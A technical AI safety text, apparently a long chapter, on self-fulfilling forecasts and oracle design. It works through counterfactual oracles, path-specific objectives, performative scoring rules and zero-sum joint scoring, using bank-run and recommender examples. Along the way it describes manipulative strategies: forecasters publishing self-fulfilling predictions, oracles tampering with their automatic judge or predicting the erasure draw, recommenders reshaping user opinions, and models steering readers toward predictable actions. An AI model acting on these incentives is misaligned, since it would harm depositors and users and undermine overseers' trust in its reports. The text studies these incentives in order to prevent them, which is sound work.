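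People can also misuse true answers. A report of 0.40 is as useful to a speculator who wants to start a run as to a regulator who wants to prevent one. According to the notes on Bostrom's book, oracles offer "limited protection against foolish use" and could give their operators great power. The safety argument in the Scientist AI follow-up does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor, such as a program that asks it which action would ruin a bank and then takes that action. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection that developers should combine with safeguards for the whole system.

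Several forecasters can together produce self-fulfilling predictions even if none can influence its own score through the outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that it is probably not enough for a model to ignore the direct effects of its own prediction, because other AI systems may also make predictions. Suppose two forecasters assess the same sound bank, and the developers score each one only when its own report is unread and the other's is in the newspaper. If one always reports 0.99, the other scores best by also reporting 0.99, because the published report will start a run. The same holds in reverse, so each forecaster's report makes the other's accurate.

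A model can also learn something other than what its score rewards. It may acquire aims in training that the score does not require, and the training algorithm can distort the score itself. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in their scores by the scores' standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change the probability the model learns to report.

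For example, suppose all the attempts for the weak bank are close to 0.40. The lower ones score better when the bank survives, and the higher ones score better when it fails. Without the division, each failure has a stronger effect on the model than each survival, because 0.40 is further from 1 than from 0. This exactly balances the greater number of survivals. The division makes the two effects equally strong, so the 60% of banks that survive outweigh the 40% that fail, and the report drifts towards 0.00.

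Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw similar overconfidence in practice. Their model placed 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the range with the division, and 7.9% without it. The outcomes were fixed in both cases, so a diagram of the forecaster's situation would not have shown the difference.

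## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only the answers nobody reads

Training on past events keeps a forecaster's answers from affecting the outcomes it is scored on, but the past becomes a worse guide as the world changes. A counterfactual oracle can keep learning from current events, because its developers score it only on answers that nobody reads. They pick those answers at random, so the oracle scores best by preparing every answer as if nobody would read it.

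### The procedure

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding of an answer an *erasure*. For the bank forecaster, the procedure has four steps.

1. The newspaper asks about a bank, and a program stores the oracle's report.
2. A random draw, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, decides whether there will be an erasure. Suppose this happens for one report in a hundred.
3. In an erasure, nobody ever sees the report. At the end of the year, an automatic judge checks a source that the developers chose beforehand, finds out whether the bank failed, and gives the oracle its score as a reward.
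4. In the other ninety-nine cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the developers switch it off. Only then does the newspaper print the report.

The oracle would get no reward for persuading people to release it, because its answer is scored only in an erasure, when nobody reads it.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in machine-learning terms, with each erasure selecting a training example. It adds that the correct answer used for scoring must come from a process the oracle's output cannot affect.

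### Why the honest report scores best

Let I be 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and let S be a proper score, such as the negative of the squared penalty. The oracle's reward is U = I × S. (Armstrong and O'Rourke write R for the reward, but R already stands for the readers here.) For given evidence, the expected reward of a report q is

E[U | D = q] = P(I = 1) × E[S(q, Y) | I = 1] + P(I = 0) × 0.

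The probability of an erasure doesn't depend on the report, so it multiplies every report's expected score by the same number. After an erasure, the outcome doesn't depend on the report either, so the assumption behind proper scoring rules, which publication violated, holds again. The best report is E[Y | I = 1], the probability that the bank fails given that nobody reads the forecast.

For a weak bank, the expected penalty is 0.0024 for a report of 0.40, 0.0025 for 0.50 and about 0.0059 for 0.99. Rarer erasures would shrink all three penalties without changing their order.

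The argument fails if the oracle can predict the draw. It could then report 0.40 when its report will be erased and anything else when people will read it, since every report that people read scores zero. Printing 0.99 for every bank in the reports people read would be optimal. Paul Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, is to wait until the system has answered before deciding which answers count.

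The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw. Under the squared penalty, only erased reports can lower the oracle's score, and they usually do, so an oracle that could affect the draw would do best to prevent erasures. If the scores were positive, it would do best to cause them.

When the oracle also chooses which event to forecast, the squared penalty can reward the wrong choice. Suppose the newspaper asks which of two banks is more likely to fail, and how likely that is. The sound bank has a 10% chance of failing and the weak bank has a 40% chance. The oracle would name the sound bank, because its fate is easier to predict and the expected penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.24. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this with a family of scores that favour the most likely event. One of them is 2Yq − q², the negative squared penalty plus Y². If the oracle honestly reports p, its expected score is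 p², which is 0.16 for the weak bank and 0.01 for the sound one.

### Two diagrams or one

In their paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues use a separate diagram for each result of the draw. In "reward mode", the unread diagram, nobody reads the answer, so no arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world. In "read mode", people read the answer but the reward is always zero, so no arrows run into the reward.

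Reward mode alone produces informative answers that nobody can use, and read mode alone gives the oracle no reason to be informative. Combining them works because the oracle chooses its report before the draw, so it must use the same policy in both modes.

We can also put both modes into one diagram by adding the draw, I, to the published diagram as a chance node. One arrow runs from I to the readers, who see the report only if there is no erasure, and another runs from I to the score. The path D → R → Y → U remains, so by the graphical criterion this diagram admits a control incentive on the outcome.

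The actual model has no such incentive, because replacing the outcome with the one that a different report would have produced never changes the score. This holds for any oracle policy and any fixed setting of the random inputs. In an erasure, the two outcomes are the same because nobody would have seen either report. Without an erasure, the outcomes may differ, but the score is zero with both.

The criterion is correct because it covers every model with those arrows, including models in which erased reports leak to the newspaper or the judge scores some reports that people have read. The design is safe because the functions at R and U never let both halves of the path operate at once. A single diagram doesn't show this, so a designer who uses one also has to check the functions.

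Scoring printed reports is a more serious leak than printing erased ones. Honest reporting on a weak bank would remain best unless the newspaper printed more than about 53% of the erased reports. But if the judge mistakenly scored one printed report in fifty, about two-thirds of all scores would come from printed reports, because they outnumber erased ones by 99 to 1. The best report for a weak bank would then be 0.90, which starts a run. Developers therefore need to be especially careful not to score printed reports.

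### The twin network

In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues use a *twin network*, a diagram of an actual and a hypothetical version of the same situation. In the bank example, both versions share the bank's condition and the number drawn. In the actual version, the newspaper prints the report, depositors react and the outcome is Y. In the hypothetical version, nobody reads the report and the outcome is Y*. The score compares the report with Y*.

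This diagram still contains the path D → R → Y, but Y has no arrow to the score, and no path leads from the report to Y*. The graph therefore rules out a control incentive on either outcome. It still allows a response incentive on the evidence, because E and Y* share the cause C (E ← C → Y*). This is the target structure described earlier, with Y* as the outcome used for scoring.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe Y* for a bank whose forecast the newspaper has printed. Erasures solve this, because Y and Y* are the same in an erasure. The draw is also independent of the report and of Y*, so

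E[I × S(D, Y)] = P(I = 1) × E[S(D, Y*)].

The four-step procedure and the twin network therefore have the same optimal policies. The procedure measures the hypothetical score on a random sample of banks. Armstrong (2019) concludes in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a system that simply predicts sequences can replace the reward-maximising oracle, so the design doesn't need a reward.

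### An experiment with fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the procedure on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the oracle's forecasts, the companies' profits are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25. If people read a forecast, investors and consumers react to it, and the company's profit becomes 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been plus 0.6 times the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input identified the company, and it learned only from erasures.

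The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for read ones. For a company with an unread profit of 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6, and reading the forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The error on a read forecast is always 0.3 times the unread profit. If every company comes up equally often, the mean squared error on read forecasts should therefore settle at about 19.1.

A forecaster scored on the published profit would forecast 10.5 for the same company and be exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its forecast would be more accurate than the oracle's but would raise the profit by 4.5 instead of 1.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke did not train a forecaster of this kind, so this comparison is only a calculation.

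The experiment confirms that a network trained on erasures learns the unread profit. It is little evidence about safety, because such a simple network, learning 26 numbers from fixed examples, had no opportunity to find a manipulative answer.

### An honest report that starts a run

Scoring only unread answers doesn't prevent the accidental run described earlier, in which an honest report ruins the third kind of bank.

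| Bank | Failure risk if nobody reads a forecast | Oracle's report | Failure risk after the newspaper prints it | Best report if printed forecasts earn scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Third kind | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With equal numbers of the three kinds, about 47% of banks would fail without forecasts, 50% with the oracle's forecasts, and 99% with those of a forecaster scored on published results.

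The oracle has no control incentive on the extra failures, because a printed report scores zero whether the bank fails or survives. It does have an impact incentive if the baseline is a forecaster that reports 0.25 for every bank. The oracle could prevent the run by reporting 0.89, which would raise its expected penalty by only 0.000009. But preventing the run wouldn't improve its score, so even that small increase makes 0.92 the better report.

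In the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant hopes that accidental effects like this will be small because the oracle doesn't search for them. Their size depends on how readers respond. If depositors here withdrew their money at a lower threshold, the effect would be larger, and at 0.40 an honest report would ruin nearly every weak bank.

The newspaper can prevent some of this harm itself. A printed report earns the oracle zero whatever happens next, so the newspaper could withhold any report of 0.90 or more, or warn the regulator privately, without changing the oracle's incentives. It only has to make sure that the regulator doesn't also learn of the erased reports.

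### Answers about a world where nobody was told

A counterfactual answer leaves out the effect of reading it, as in the earlier example of the rescued bank. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer therefore describes the wrong world, one in which nobody reads it.

The objection matters to a depositor in the third kind of bank, who reads 0.92 when the risk is now 0.99, and to an investor who reads 6 when the profit will be 7.8. It doesn't matter for sound and weak banks, because an honest forecast leaves their risk unchanged. Someone who knows how readers react can correct the forecast, as in the company example, where they would multiply it by 1.3. But for most questions nobody has such a formula.

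Heitzig proposes that an oracle should account for its influence and report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted some part of the set as their answer. Several sets may qualify, and the oracle reports the smallest, so it cannot choose between self-fulfilling answers.

For the third kind of bank, suppose the answer has to be a range, and depositors flee if the whole range is at or above 0.90. The calculation starts at 0.92, the risk if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 0.92 would lead to a risk of 0.99, so the range has to extend to 0.99. Announcing any part of that range would also lead to 0.99, so the range stops there and the oracle reports "0.92 to 0.99". For a weak bank, the calculation starts at 0.40 and never reaches the self-fulfilling 0.99, because announcing 0.40 would not start a run.

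This method requires estimates of how people would respond to answers the oracle has never given. Heitzig lists obtaining these estimates as an open problem, since each outcome shows only how people responded to the answer they received.

The predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats publishing an answer as an intervention. For the third kind of bank, it would estimate the risk at 0.92 if the newspaper printed 0.89, and at 0.99 if the newspaper printed 0.92. If no answer would come true once printed, as in the earlier Covid-19 example, the program that otherwise chooses between fixed points can choose the answer that would have the smallest error once printed.

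### Learning from few scored answers

The oracle learns only from erased forecasts, but each erasure deprives the newspaper of an answer. To estimate the failure rate of weak banks with a standard error of 0.05, the oracle needs about 96 scored forecasts of weak banks. If half of all banks are weak and one forecast in a hundred is erased, that takes about 19,200 forecasts. Erasing one in ten would reduce the number to about 1,920, but the newspaper would lose 10% of its answers instead of 1%.

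*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also points out that the training is slow and wastes useful information. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design partly offsets this by letting one erasure cover many questions and rewarding the oracle with the sum of the scores on those questions.

Answers are especially unreliable early in training. If an untrained oracle chose its reports at random, 11 of the 101 possible reports would start a run, so the newspaper would ruin about one bank in nine. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* therefore suggests training the oracle on other data before anyone reads its answers, then using erasures to keep it up to date.

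The same discussion raises a concern about giving printed reports zero reward. This is harmless in theory because it affects all reports equally, but zero is a perfect score under the squared penalty, so a bad report that happened never to be erased would look perfect to a learner with little data. The suggested remedy is to skip the learning step whenever people read the answer.

### When people ask again

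People who don't get an answer may look for one elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that nobody should ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

The company with an unread profit of 6 shows why. Suppose that after every erasure, investors ask a second oracle, which forecasts 6, and the profit rises to 7.8 when they read it. The first oracle earns its reward only in erasures, so if it can anticipate this, its best forecast is about 7.8. If the second oracle can expect a third to replace it, the second will forecast about 7.8 and the first about 8.9. As the chain gets longer, the first oracle's forecast approaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure that the design was meant to avoid. Rubi and Johannes add that users who want an answer may put the same question to the same oracle in different words, which contaminates the training in the same way.

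Competing developers could also recreate the earlier problem of two forecasters that make each other's predictions come true. If two companies each erase one answer in a hundred independently, people can still read the second company's answer in 99% of the cases where the first company's is erased. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles* traces the problem to the lack of a shared random draw. If all oracles shared one draw for each question, an erasure would hide every oracle's answer, but rival companies would have to agree on which questions were the same.

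Another option is to fill the gap with something harmless. Rubi and Johannes suggest an oracle that predicts what would happen if a simpler system with fixed probabilities answered in its place. In the bank example, the newspaper could print the average failure rate of 0.25 whenever it erased a report. That figure wouldn't start a run, and readers would have less reason to look elsewhere.

### The automatic judge

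Everything so far assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the judge, a condition that Armstrong and O'Rourke state explicitly. The oracle still has a control incentive on its score, as any forecaster with a response incentive must. In an erasure, only the judge receives the report.

A simple judge offers few opportunities for tampering. It can store the report until the result is known, then compute the distance between the two numbers. *Counterfactual Oracles* originally treated such a judge as secure, but its author reconsidered after commenters objected that the judge is still a physical machine. One trained system might try to minimise its real error, while another might try to minimise the number the machine calculates. The two behave identically until they have a chance to tamper with the machine, so their scores before then don't reveal which one the developers have trained.

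How much this matters depends on what the oracle can output. A report chosen from 101 numbers is unlikely to corrupt a program that subtracts it from another number, but a long text is more likely to exploit a bug. Low-bandwidth oracles, which can only choose from a short list of safe answers, rely on the same idea. The source of the results can also be compromised. If a hostile government gained control of the bank register, the oracle would score best by predicting what that government would write in it.

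The need for a judge also limits which questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tries the treatment during an erasure and the judge can measure the result. Similarly, an oracle asked whether a rescue would save a bank can learn only if the regulator carries out some rescues without seeing its answer.

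Finally, the judge must reward each answer separately. In the earlier two-question example, the forecaster exaggerated its first report to make a regulator inspect the second bank. Erasures don't remove that incentive if the oracle maximises its total reward. When the first bank is weak, exaggerating lowers the oracle's reward by 0.01 if the first report is erased, which happens one time in a hundred. It raises the reward by 0.0225 if the regulator reads the first report and the second is erased, which happens almost as often. Switching the oracle off after each answer prevents this only if it also doesn't try to increase the rewards of later runs.

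### Erasure only in the planning model

Koen Holtman's version of the oracle, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, lets people read every answer. It uses two diagrams, each representing a world. The *learning world* is the real one, in which the system answers questions and records what happens. A machine-learning component uses this record to build a model that predicts how the world will develop. The *planning world* is a simulation based on that model, where people always see a blank screen.

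To answer a question, the system finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world, then displays it in the real world. In the simulation, the answer affects its own quality rating, but no path leads from it to the simulated people, so there is no control incentive on what they do. An inaccurate learned model produces wrong answers, but the system still has no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on people.

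The newspaper now gets every answer, and no judge has to reward the answers. The difficulty now is that the learned model must predict what happens after a blank screen, even though the real screen is never blank. Suppose the record contains only banks whose forecasts the newspaper printed, and 99% of the third kind failed after a high forecast. A learner with no other data can't tell that only 92% would have failed without a printed forecast, so it may report 0.99.

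Holtman interprets the original design's random erasures as exploration, which means trying an unusual action to find out what it does. A system of this kind could use occasional erasures purely as data for its model. It could also learn from times when people got an answer to a different question. If the newspaper prints a forecast about one bank, depositors at an unrelated bank learn nothing about their own, so the second bank's fate shows what happens without a forecast.

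Without such data, the system can end up making self-fulfilling forecasts even though it has no incentive to do so. Suppose it predicts each year's profit by assuming that last year's profit would have been the same without a published forecast. If its first forecast is 6, the profit is 7.8. It then forecasts 7.8, and the profit is 8.88. The forecasts keep rising towards 10.5, the figure that a forecaster scored on its published forecasts would have chosen from the start.

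## Other ways to remove the control incentive and keep the answers informative

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. Other designs let people read every answer. They change other parts of the system, such as the outcome used for scoring, the scoring rule, the number of forecasters or the range of possible reports. In the bank example, a successful design would stop the forecaster whose reports are published from gaining by reporting 0.99, while still rewarding it for distinguishing sound banks from weak ones.

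### Scoring a report as if readers had not reacted

The test for a control incentive compares a report's actual score with the score it would get if one variable kept the value it has under a different report. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training the system on that hypothetical score.

In a *path-specific objective*, the designer picks a default decision d₀ and a variable Z that the system should not use as a means to an end. The objective is the score that decision d would receive if Z had the value it takes under d₀. The decision then affects the objective only through paths that avoid Z.

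In the bank example, Z is the readers' reaction and the default could be a report of 0.10. In the earlier table, this fixes the newspaper's copy at 0.10 and lets the forecaster choose only the envelope's copy. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, giving 0.10 for a sound bank and 0.40 for a weak one.

The objective removes the arrow from D to R in the diagram of the forecaster's training, although the real newspaper still has readers. The response incentive remains because the evidence still predicts the outcome and the report still affects the score directly.

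Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for variables they call *delicate*, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say which values are good and deliberate changes can easily do harm. The designer only has to make sure that the system gains nothing by changing the person's beliefs, and doesn't have to decide which beliefs are best.

This method differs from penalising change. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If the push is scored as if the person were still on the path, the agent takes the long way instead. If the person falls in by accident, however, this agent takes the short way, so it responds to the person's position but has no incentive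 to control it.

The method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it. The third kind of bank fails this condition, because an honest report of 0.92 still starts a run.

### Clicks predicted from original opinions

A system that recommends posts can earn more clicks by changing what its users like. In the diagram, the choice of posts affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. In 2020, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks it would have received if the user's opinions had not changed. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a path-specific objective that fixes opinions at their original value.

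Koen Holtman, whose planning-world oracle appeared earlier, gives an example in which a user sees five posts in a row and leaves after declining one. The user opens each cat post with probability 0.5 and the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading that panda post makes them fond of pandas, and they open all the rest.

| Sequence | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with original opinions |
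|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises actual clicks shows pandas, which changes opinions in a way that leads to more clicks. Scoring the system on original opinions makes it show cats instead, and it then gets about half as many clicks because that change no longer happens.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the approach in the simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Twenty recommenders learned over 2,000 steps, and every ten steps the best ones replaced the worst. Users who clicked became more loyal, and all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as legitimate to influence.

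Across 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy or affecting loyalty. They added less than 15% to training time. But interests still changed, somewhat even when recommendations were random. Removing the incentive could not make this environment stable, because showing people a topic was enough to increase their interest in it.

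### A counterfactual that experiments may not reveal

To calculate a path-specific objective, the designer has to know what would happen in a situation that may never occur, and sometimes no experiment can determine this.

Suppose posts A and B each put half of users in a good mood and half in a bad one. Each user's opinion follows their mood, and the user clicks whenever the two match, which in reality always happens. The designer wants to count the direct effect of mood on clicks but not the effect of changed opinions, with post A as the default. To do this, the designer needs to know whether a user would click in the mood that B produces but with the opinion that A would have produced.

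Everyone would click if both posts put each user in the same mood, and nobody would if they put each user in opposite moods. An experiment that shows each user one post would give the same results in both cases. Even an experimenter who could set opinions directly would see half the users click either way.

The problem arises when the decision affects a variable, here mood, that influences the score both through the delicate variable and by a route that the objective counts. Farquhar and colleagues note that this generally happens when actions have effects over several steps. Designers can still get an answer by adding an assumption. For example, if they assume that the moods produced by A and B are independent, half the users would click. Such assumptions are easiest to justify in a simulation that the designers built.

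For real systems, the paper suggests three ways to approximate the delicate variable's baseline:

- predict what would happen under a trusted default policy;
- use a rule for how the variable usually changes;
- keep the variable at its current value.

These baselines must not depend on the decision being scored. If they don't, even a poor approximation removes the control incentive on the delicate variable, but it may reward the wrong answers.

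The mood problem doesn't arise in the published bank example because the report affects the outcome only through depositors' reactions. When the newspaper withholds a forecast, the outcome shows what happens if depositors don't react to it. A counterfactual oracle gets the same information from erasures.

User preferences are harder because nobody observes them directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, infer them from past clicks. Their method assumes a known *choice model*, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item on offer. They train a neural network to predict preferences that would explain the user's choices under this formula. To estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences, they let it interact with the trained network.

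This also assumes that the model's predictions remain good for recommenders that were not in its training data. Carroll and colleagues hope that past data from many different recommenders would make this likely. They use the preferences people would develop under random recommendations as their baseline for "natural" change.

They tested the method on 10,000 recorded ten-step histories of simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Even when the choice model was somewhat wrong, the estimates were nearly as good as those calculated from the true rules of preference change. They then trained recommenders on the learned model. Adding terms for users' initial and natural preferences reduced engagement from 6.40 to 5.48, but raised the value of the recommendations, as measured by users' initial preferences, from −1.24 to 5.61.

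Their objective still includes engagement under the preferences that the recommender has changed. Unlike a path-specific objective, it therefore keeps the control incentive and adds other goals to counteract it.

### When two variables share information

Farquhar and colleagues relate the stability problem to an objection that Armstrong and Gorman raised in 2021. In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon is excellent, and buys it. A designer could remove the incentive to mislead players by predicting purchases from each player's original ranking of the weapons.

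Suppose a cheap sword and an expensive mace are equally good. A player who loses to a mace ranks it higher and learns how to use one. The system has no data on players who have learned to use maces but kept their original ranking, so it could predict purchases equally well from rankings or from skills. If it uses skills, holding the ranking fixed has no effect on its predictions, and it keeps matching players with opponents who carry maces.

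A similar problem could affect the bank. Suppose a high published forecast always frightens both depositors and the bank's lenders, but only the depositors' withdrawals cause the bank to fail. The designers score the forecaster as if depositors had stayed calm, using a model learned from past banks. If the model correctly attributes failures to depositors, it estimates a sound bank's risk at 0.10. If it attributes them to lenders, it estimates the risk at 0.99, and the forecaster publishes 0.99. The designers can't tell from past data which model is right, because depositors and lenders always fled at the same time.

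Holtman replied that the designer can add the second variable to the diagram and fix its value too. In the bank example, this would mean treating both depositors and lenders as calm. Fixing enough variables leaves a matchmaking system with little reason to choose one opponent over another, and Holtman observes that picking opponents at random would be simpler. A forecaster's score, however, also depends directly on its report, so the designers can fix every reaction that leads to the outcome and still reward accuracy.

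Holtman also distinguished the incentive to influence a variable from the power to do so. Fixing the original ranking removes the control incentive on the ranking, but the matches still change what players think. If every available post changes people's opinions, a recommender will change them whatever its objective. This distinction explains what the method is meant to achieve, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a system that relies on a proxy can behave just as if it were trying to change the ranking.

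### Scoring rules for reports that affect outcomes

Another approach leaves the outcome alone and looks for a scoring rule under which the best report is accurate even after publication. As before, let f(q) be the probability of failure after a report of q. If f changes at most L times as fast as the report, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best report under the squared penalty satisfies

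|q − f(q)| ≤ L × |q − ½|.

The error is therefore at most L/2. If L is less than 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and the best report is within L/(1 − L) × |q − ½| of that point.

Both limits can be exact. In the earlier example, the weak bank's failure risk moves one tenth of the way from 0.40 toward the published figure. Without rounding to hundredths, the best report is 0.3875 and the resulting risk is 0.39875. The error is 0.01125, or 0.1 × 0.1125.

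The limits are usually looser with more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided that L is known. Take the earlier case in which the weak bank's risk moves halfway toward the published figure and the squared penalty favours a report of 0.00. Now suppose the score is

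e^(50q) × (1/50 + Y − q),

where Y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. This score is strictly proper when the report has no influence. With the halfway influence, the best report is 0.42 and the resulting risk is 0.41.

The drawback of this score is that it penalizes the same small error about 3.3 million times as heavily for a weak bank as for a sound one, so a forecaster in training would have almost no reason to learn about sound banks. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such tight accuracy limits has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L.

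Rewarding accuracy with the exponential score instead of the squared penalty also doesn't remove the control incentive. For the published bank, the exponential score favours the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.99 even more strongly, so the evidence again has no response incentive.

Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss training methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the report, then measure the new probabilities and repeat. For the bank, a forecaster that starts at 0.10 or 0.40 stays there, while one that starts at 0.95 moves to 0.99. These methods don't choose a fixed point for its score, but they can still end at a bad one. For the third kind of bank, the forecaster moves from 0.92 to 0.99 after the first run.

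### Rewarding the better outcome

Some forecasters can affect events through actions other than their reports. Shi, Conitzer and Guo give the example of a company that lets employees bet on whether a product will launch on time (*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, 2009). An employee who bets against the launch could profit by sabotaging it. They study *principal-aligned* scoring, which never rewards participants for doing something the organiser would dislike.

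For the bank, one such rule adds 1 to the negative squared penalty if the bank survives. A forecaster who reports a failure probability of q then scores 1 − q² if the bank survives and −(1 − q)² if it fails. The score for survival is never lower than the score for failure, so a forecaster able to embezzle the bank's money could not raise its score by ruining the bank. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honest reporting still gives the best expected score when nobody reads the forecast.

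The bonus also prevents the self-fulfilling run. If the forecast is published, a report of 0.10 on a sound bank has an expected score of 0.81, while a report of 0.99 has an expected score of 0.0001. For a weak bank, a report of 0.40 has an expected score of 0.36. The forecaster still has both a response incentive and a control incentive, but the control incentive now favours keeping the bank open.

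A preference for survival can also distort reports. For the third kind of bank, honestly reporting 0.92 would start a run and score −0.0048, while reporting 0.89 would avoid the run and score 0.0055, so the forecaster understates the risk. Many people would welcome that result, but it relies on the designers to decide which outcomes are better, which is much harder when the forecast could affect an election than when the question is whether a bank should fail.

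Shi and colleagues also find that principal-aligned scoring with n participants may cost the organiser on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without this protection. In the bank example, every forecaster who could ruin the bank would need a separate bonus. The expense matters if the forecasters are people who want money, but probably matters less if the reward is only a number used in training.

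### Forecasters scored against each other

A forecaster can report what would happen under each action its reader might take. This *conditional forecast* already accounts for the reader's response, so the forecaster should not need to influence that response to be accurate. But it may still have an incentive to steer the reader toward the action whose result is easiest to predict.

The bank in the earlier example will fail with probability 0.95 if left alone and 0.50 if a regulator rescues it. The regulator asks the forecaster for both probabilities and chooses the action with the lower risk. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the regulator rescues the bank and the expected penalty is 0.25. If it falsely reports that a rescued bank would fail with probability 0.96, the regulator leaves the bank alone and the expected penalty falls to 0.0475.

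*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a similar case in a hospital. Extra care would reduce some patients' risk of death from 90% to 20%, but a forecaster scores better by making the care look useless. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if the reader always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster.

Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's reward is its own score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. If the regulator chooses an action whose result is easier to predict, all the forecasters' accuracy improves equally and none of them gains.

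The main theorem also requires the reader to consider only the most favourable forecast for each action, then choose the action that looks best. Under these rules, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the reader takes the action that is truly best and receives honest forecasts about it. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule can work.

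In the regulator's case, if both forecasters tell the same lie, either can gain by switching to the honest forecast. Suppose both say that a rescued bank would fail with probability 0.96. Both score zero. If one switched to the honest 0.50, the regulator would choose the rescue and that forecaster would gain 0.46², or about 0.21. Now suppose both falsely say that the bank would fail with probability 0.10 if left alone. One could switch to the honest 0.95 without changing the regulator's decision, and would gain 0.85², or about 0.72.

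Competition would not remove the control incentive without conditional forecasts. Suppose two forecasters each give a single probability that a sound bank will fail, and the newspaper prints the higher one. If one reports 0.10, the other can report 0.99, start a run and outscore the first by about 0.79. With conditional forecasts, the honest forecaster would already have given 0.99 as the risk of failure if 0.99 were printed, so its rival would gain nothing.

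The causal diagram still contains a path from each report through the regulator's action and the outcome to the score. But when the forecasts are identical, the outcome affects both penalties equally and cancels out of the difference. The control incentive on the outcome disappears because of how the score is calculated, which the diagram alone doesn't show. Each forecaster still has a response incentive on evidence about the chosen action, because a less accurate report would score worse than the rival's.

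Forecasters have no reason to lie in forecasts about actions that nobody takes but, within limits, no reason to be accurate either. A reader who needs those forecasts can sometimes choose at random among the actions that seem acceptable. Hudson proves that, under some further conditions, this makes honesty strictly best for every action that might be chosen.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, even honest reports can mislead the reader. Suppose a weak bank would fail with probability 0.40 if left alone and 0.35 if rescued. One forecaster knows both probabilities. The other knows the effect of a rescue but not the bank's condition, so it reports the average of 0.25 for leaving the bank alone. The regulator believes the more favourable figure and wrongly leaves the bank alone. The better-informed forecaster wins by 0.0225, whereas a rescue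 would have produced a tie.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated reader was more likely to choose actions with better predicted results. Training deliberately rewarded the models for influencing that choice. One version of zero-sum training compared a model with an identical copy, and another compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, made by randomly switching off parts of its network.

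Ordinary training produced the best accuracy on the chosen actions, but predictions across all actions improved early and then became much worse. The models had learned to steer the reader toward predictable results, and the reader's benefit stopped growing. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and the reader's benefit kept rising, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant. Zero-sum training with two different predictions also removed steering that a model had already learned, faster than training that only stopped rewarding influence. These results support the theorem in a small artificial setting, but don't show how the method would work with a large language model forecasting real events.

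Collusion is another risk, but forecasters can't increase their combined score, because it is always zero. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) also considers equilibria in which no group of forecasters can gain by changing its reports together. Hudson proves that in these equilibria, a reader who averages the forecasts and has suitably consistent preferences still chooses the action that is actually best.

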